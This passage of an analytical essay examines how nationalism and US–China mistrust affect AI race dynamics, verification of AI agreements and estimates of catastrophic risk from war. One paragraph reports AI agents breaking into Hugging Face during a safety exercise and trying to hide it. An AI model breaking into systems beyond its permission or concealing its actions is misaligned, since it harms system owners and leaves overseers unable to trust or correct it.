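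The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, who may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but they find hope in growing public concern, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. However, their model depends on what governments believe about the danger, and voters' worries do not always change those beliefs.

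The strongest objection to all these arguments is that China might race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing could make sense if a rival were certain to race. They answer that China is not certain to race, and that American policy affects whether it does. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on leaders recognising the danger. If one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other puts it at 1%, more trust will not give them the same interests.

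### Checking an AI agreement

Even if two governments wanted to stop, each would need to know whether the other had. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Satellites can find these buildings, much as they found missile silos. The chips come from only a few manufacturers, so a government could try to record where each one goes.

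None of this shows what the chips are doing. The same data centre can run a customer service program one week and train a dangerous model the next. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, so a limit on computing power that works this year may be too loose later. And once someone has trained a model, a person could carry a copy out of the building on storage devices.

Counting the chips inside a country would miss those it uses elsewhere, as the American restrictions on renting computing power abroad imply. Tracking chips is also difficult. In November 2026 the US government was investigating suspected smuggling of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the US cannot always track its own exports, an international body would probably struggle too.

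Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more, but they might also steal a model or find out how to sabotage it. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would check that the records matched the developer's account of its work. Inspectors would not need to watch everything, so the method, like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, would limit what they learned.

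No government is known to use such a system for an international agreement. It would also work only for chips that inspectors knew about, so it would not cover a secret data centre. How much this matters depends on the agreement. A country would find it hard to hide a data centre as large as the world's biggest, but a ban on smaller experiments would be much harder to check. Roussel and colleagues mention the lack of verification as an obstacle to a moratorium but leave it out of their model. Until governments can check more, the case against racing supports pursuing an agreement more strongly than it shows that one would hold.

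### The American and Chinese talks

Mistrust almost ended the first official talks between the United States and China on AI. At the 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Their suspicion had some basis, because a limit would have preserved an American lead. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 that nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

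The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing talks with China. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Fear had also led rival governments to set up the hotline of 1963. In late September, after Xi Jinping visited the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

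Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If such agents shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might think the United States had attacked it. A prompt warning through the channel could prevent retaliation.

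But a warning is useful only if the other side believes it, and a government that had deliberately attacked a hospital could also call the attack an accident. To prove its innocence, the United States might have to share records that revealed how its AI worked. It would also be admitting that a developer had lost control and showing China what its systems could do. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

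The governments have settled few of the details. The White House announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count or what information each side would provide, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

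The agreement does not slow the competition. Trump does not want to share American technology with China, which rules out the kind of bargain *The IAEA Solution* describes. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His dislike of "globalist" rules is nationalist, but his objection to control in general covers American rules too. However, he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

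Bessent presented a more cooperative plan in a speech that month. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the exchange planned for November as due. It is unclear whether it took place that month, and no results are public.

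Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It does not define a major operation, and neither side could easily check whether the other's officers had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

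Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Rivals can evidently agree on measures against misunderstanding while they continue to race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If he is right, the two governments are nearly level and enmity is high, the conditions under which the race models predict the least caution.

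## How much of the danger can be attributed to nationalism and mistrust

The best-known estimates of catastrophic risk from international politics concern war between great powers or the use of nuclear weapons. None of them isolates the effect of nationalism, but they indicate the size and uncertainty of the danger that nationalism might be adding to.

### Estimates of the danger from war

Toby Ord thinks that war between great powers effectively adds more than one percentage point to the existential risk of the next century, according to Wiblin and colleagues. He puts the total risk at one in six, so war accounts for at least 6% of it. Yet AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he puts the chance of nuclear war ending humanity in the next 100 years at only about one in 1,000. Most of his figure for war must therefore come from other dangers that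 war or the fear of it would make worse, such as engineered diseases and AI. These figures are Ord's own judgements. He reaches 10% for AI, for example, by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future.

*Great power conflict*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The two ends of the range come from different methods.

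The upper estimate is based on a model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths in wars since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but a few enormous wars raised the average to 334,000. In Braumoeller's model, any war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of growing large enough to kill everyone. If 50 wars broke out in a century, the chance that one of them would grow that large is about 1.5%. The author thinks this is too high, because such a war would have to be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War and leaders would have strong reasons to stop it first.

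The lower end of the range is based on the risk from weapons. 80,000 Hours had already put the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over 100 years, and the author attributes half of that, 0.005%, to major conflict. The author assumes the same figure for each of biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war, which brings the total to 0.025%.

The author puts the chance of a war that causes extinction at 0.025% to 1%, then doubles both figures to allow for smaller wars that permanently change history for the worse, for example by leaving a dictatorship in control of much of the world. The doubling is little more than a guess. The range also leaves out the indirect effects that seem to make up most of Ord's figure, so the two estimates overlap but do not really agree.

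Estimates of a single danger vary just as much. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) reports that academics at a conference in Oxford put the chance of extinction through nuclear war this century at 1%. That is ten times Ord's figure and 100 times the figure from 80,000 Hours, although the definitions differ slightly.

The chance of a great-power war is easier to estimate, but still uncertain. Such wars have broken out about twice a century for 500 years, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. At that rate, the world had only a 20% chance of avoiding one for 80 years after 1945. The long peace is therefore some evidence that war has become less likely, but it could also be luck. An 80,000 Hours article puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. 80,000 Hours lists honour, status and revenge among the reasons for war, and nationalism could strengthen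 all three, but the estimate gives them no separate weight.

### What nuclear experts and forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will have killed more than ten million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the experts gave estimates between 1% and 18.5%.

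It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next one to six months, not the next 20 years. Experts have given high estimates before. In a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that does not show they were wrong, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

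The median expert would roughly triple their estimate of catastrophe if they knew that a conflict between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people by 2030, and would multiply it by 2.3 if they knew that China would invade Taiwan by then. But the experts thought the invasion much more likely, at 25% compared with 5% for the Russian-American conflict. If one person held all these median views, ruling out an invasion would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to about 2.8%, while ruling out the Russian-American conflict would lower it only to about 4.4%.

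These changes are not estimates of cause and effect, because an invasion would also be a sign that relations were already very bad. For policies, Williams and colleagues asked participants to consider only the effects of the policy itself. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Reduction in risk, experts | Reduction in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
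| Secure crisis communications among all nuclear powers | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Each nuclear power reviews its own safeguards against accidents and false alarms | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint assessment and limits on risky AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear powers ratify the test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| The American president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| A treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
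| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked |

The experts' six separate reductions add up to 94%, far more than the 50% they expected from adopting all six policies. They evidently thought that the policies would prevent some of the same catastrophes. Risk factors such as nationalism and war likewise contribute to some of the same catastrophes.

The two most popular policies require little trust between states. A government can review its own safeguards whatever it thinks of its rivals, and it can install a secure line even to an enemy. If the experts are right, states could remove much of the danger while still mistrusting each other. Sceptics in the survey objected that governments might not answer the line in a crisis and that it would not address the underlying causes of conflict.

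Participants expected less from gestures of goodwill. Summits between adversaries would not change the median participant's forecast. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which describes a later article on the survey, respondents also considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first relatively unimportant. This fits Kydd's argument about costly signals, since any government can make such a promise.

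The survey had no question about nationalism. The closest one was about whether countries' scores for liberal democracy would change, but the researchers left out its results because a typing error led participants to answer different versions of it.

### The Doomsday Clock as a gauge

The Doomsday Clock was 12 times as far from midnight at the end of the Cold War as it is now. This does not mean the danger has grown twelvefold, because the Clock's setting is not a probability. A single setting also covers nuclear weapons, biology, climate change and AI, so it does not measure how much each contributes. Williams and colleagues contrast the Clock, which they say draws on around 20 experts, with their own larger survey, in which each participant had to give probabilities.

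The Clock's history is another reason for caution. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, much further away than it is now, and the Bulletin moved it back to 12 minutes in 1963.

The Clock's defenders reply that it is meant as a warning, not a measurement. This answers complaints about its precision well. It may also excuse the Clock's setting in 1962, because the Clock reflects conditions that last for years and the Cuban missile crisis was over in 13 days. But a warning is not evidence of how much nationalism matters. The panel moved the Clock in 2026 partly because it already believed that nationalism was making the world more dangerous, so citing the move in support of that belief would be circular.

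### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows one way to attribute part of the danger to nationalism. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year when great powers are on tolerable terms and 0.2% when relations are hostile. Over 25 years, the chance is about 2.5% (1 − 0.999²⁵) on tolerable terms and about 4.9% (1 − 0.998²⁵) with hostile relations. Suppose also that nationalism raises the chance of hostile relations over those years from 40% to 50%. Nationalism then adds a tenth of the difference, or about 0.24 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe.

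The total chance of catastrophe in this example is about 3.7%, so nationalism accounts for about 7% of the danger. Hostile relations account for about a third, since the total would fall to 2.5% without them. Nationalism's share is much smaller because relations would have a 40% chance of being hostile even without it.

None of these numbers comes from evidence, and the result is very sensitive to them. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

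| Assumption | Nationalism's contribution, in percentage points | Share of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.24 | 7% |
| Nationalism raises the chance of hostile relations to 80% | 0.96 | 22% |
| Hostile relations raise the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.5% | 0.93 | 13% |
| Hostile relations raise the yearly chance only to 0.11% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Both yearly chances are ten times lower | 0.02 | 7% |
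| Nationalism also adds 0.02 points to the yearly chance directly | 0.72 | 17% |

When both yearly chances are ten times lower, nationalism's contribution falls by 90% but its share stays the same. Two people could therefore agree about how much nationalism worsens international relations and still disagree widely about how many catastrophes it will cause.

The last row includes harm that nationalism does without making relations hostile, such as cuts to outbreak detection. Even a very small effect triples nationalism's contribution, because it applies every year whether or not relations are hostile. But if half of nationalism's apparent effect on relations arises because hostility makes countries more nationalistic, the original contribution falls to 0.12 points.

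### Why a small share can still matter

Tse compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which causes several diseases. A factor that makes many dangers slightly worse can do more harm than one of those dangers. Ord's estimates are 10% for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. Suppose, again only for illustration, that nationalism is responsible for 5% of each. It would then contribute 0.5 percentage points through AI, 0.17 through pandemics and 0.005 through nuclear war. The total is about 0.67 points, more than six times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Most of that total comes from AI, so anyone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does should think nationalism matters less.

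Even an important cause may be a poor target for people trying to reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours counts five kinds of catastrophe that great-power conflict could bring about, so reducing international tension would reduce all five risks. But the author guesses that lowering the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. If the five risks are of similar size, effort spent on reducing tension achieves at most half as much as the same effort spent on a specific risk. The author admits that this calculation is very rough.

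Rivalry may also reduce some dangers. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines seven ways competition could affect catastrophic risk, through war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technology. It concludes that most of them probably raise the risk, but the size of the effects is very uncertain, and in some cases so is their direction. Larger nuclear arsenals, for instance, may make war less likely but more destructive. Fear can also prompt caution. In the nuclear survey, about 15% of participants said they would lower their forecast of catastrophe if a weapon went off by accident, because the shock might lead governments to act.

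### What evidence would narrow the range

Forecasters could estimate the risk under a nationalist government and under a plausible alternative, counting only the effects of the government itself. To find out which forecasters were accurate, researchers would need to ask about events in the next year or two, such as a state leaving an agreement or ignoring a hotline call. Such forecasts are practical even in a crisis. Open Nuclear Network's *Can We Predict the Next Crisis?* describes work on India and Pakistan and on Israel and Iran that identified the events likely to precede conflicts and produced forecasts within 12 hours.

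Better forecasts would not settle every argument, because advisers who agree on every probability can still recommend different policies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which reports a pilot study comparing forecasters with experts, quotes an account of the American debate during the Cuban missile crisis. In that account, hawks favoured whatever was most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves favoured whatever made nuclear war least likely.

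Researchers could repeat Bertoli's study of close elections with candidates sorted by nationalism. They would need about 770 close elections, half of them won by nationalists, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostile relations from 40% to 50%. They would need fewer if they measured outcomes they can count every year, such as threats and military incidents. But China has no competitive national elections to study, and results from small democracies may not apply to nuclear powers.

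Near-misses are more direct evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Tse mentions a paper that lists almost 40 of them. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban missile crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane flying to the Arctic made a navigation error and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time, but Nikita Khrushchev asked John F. Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. He might have accepted more readily that it was a mistake if tensions had been lower.

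Researchers could record how each incident began, what the two governments believed about each other at the time, and what stopped it from getting worse. They would have to include the false alarms that officers dismissed within minutes, because studying only the most frightening incidents cannot show whether mistrust made them frightening. Many of the records needed are still secret.
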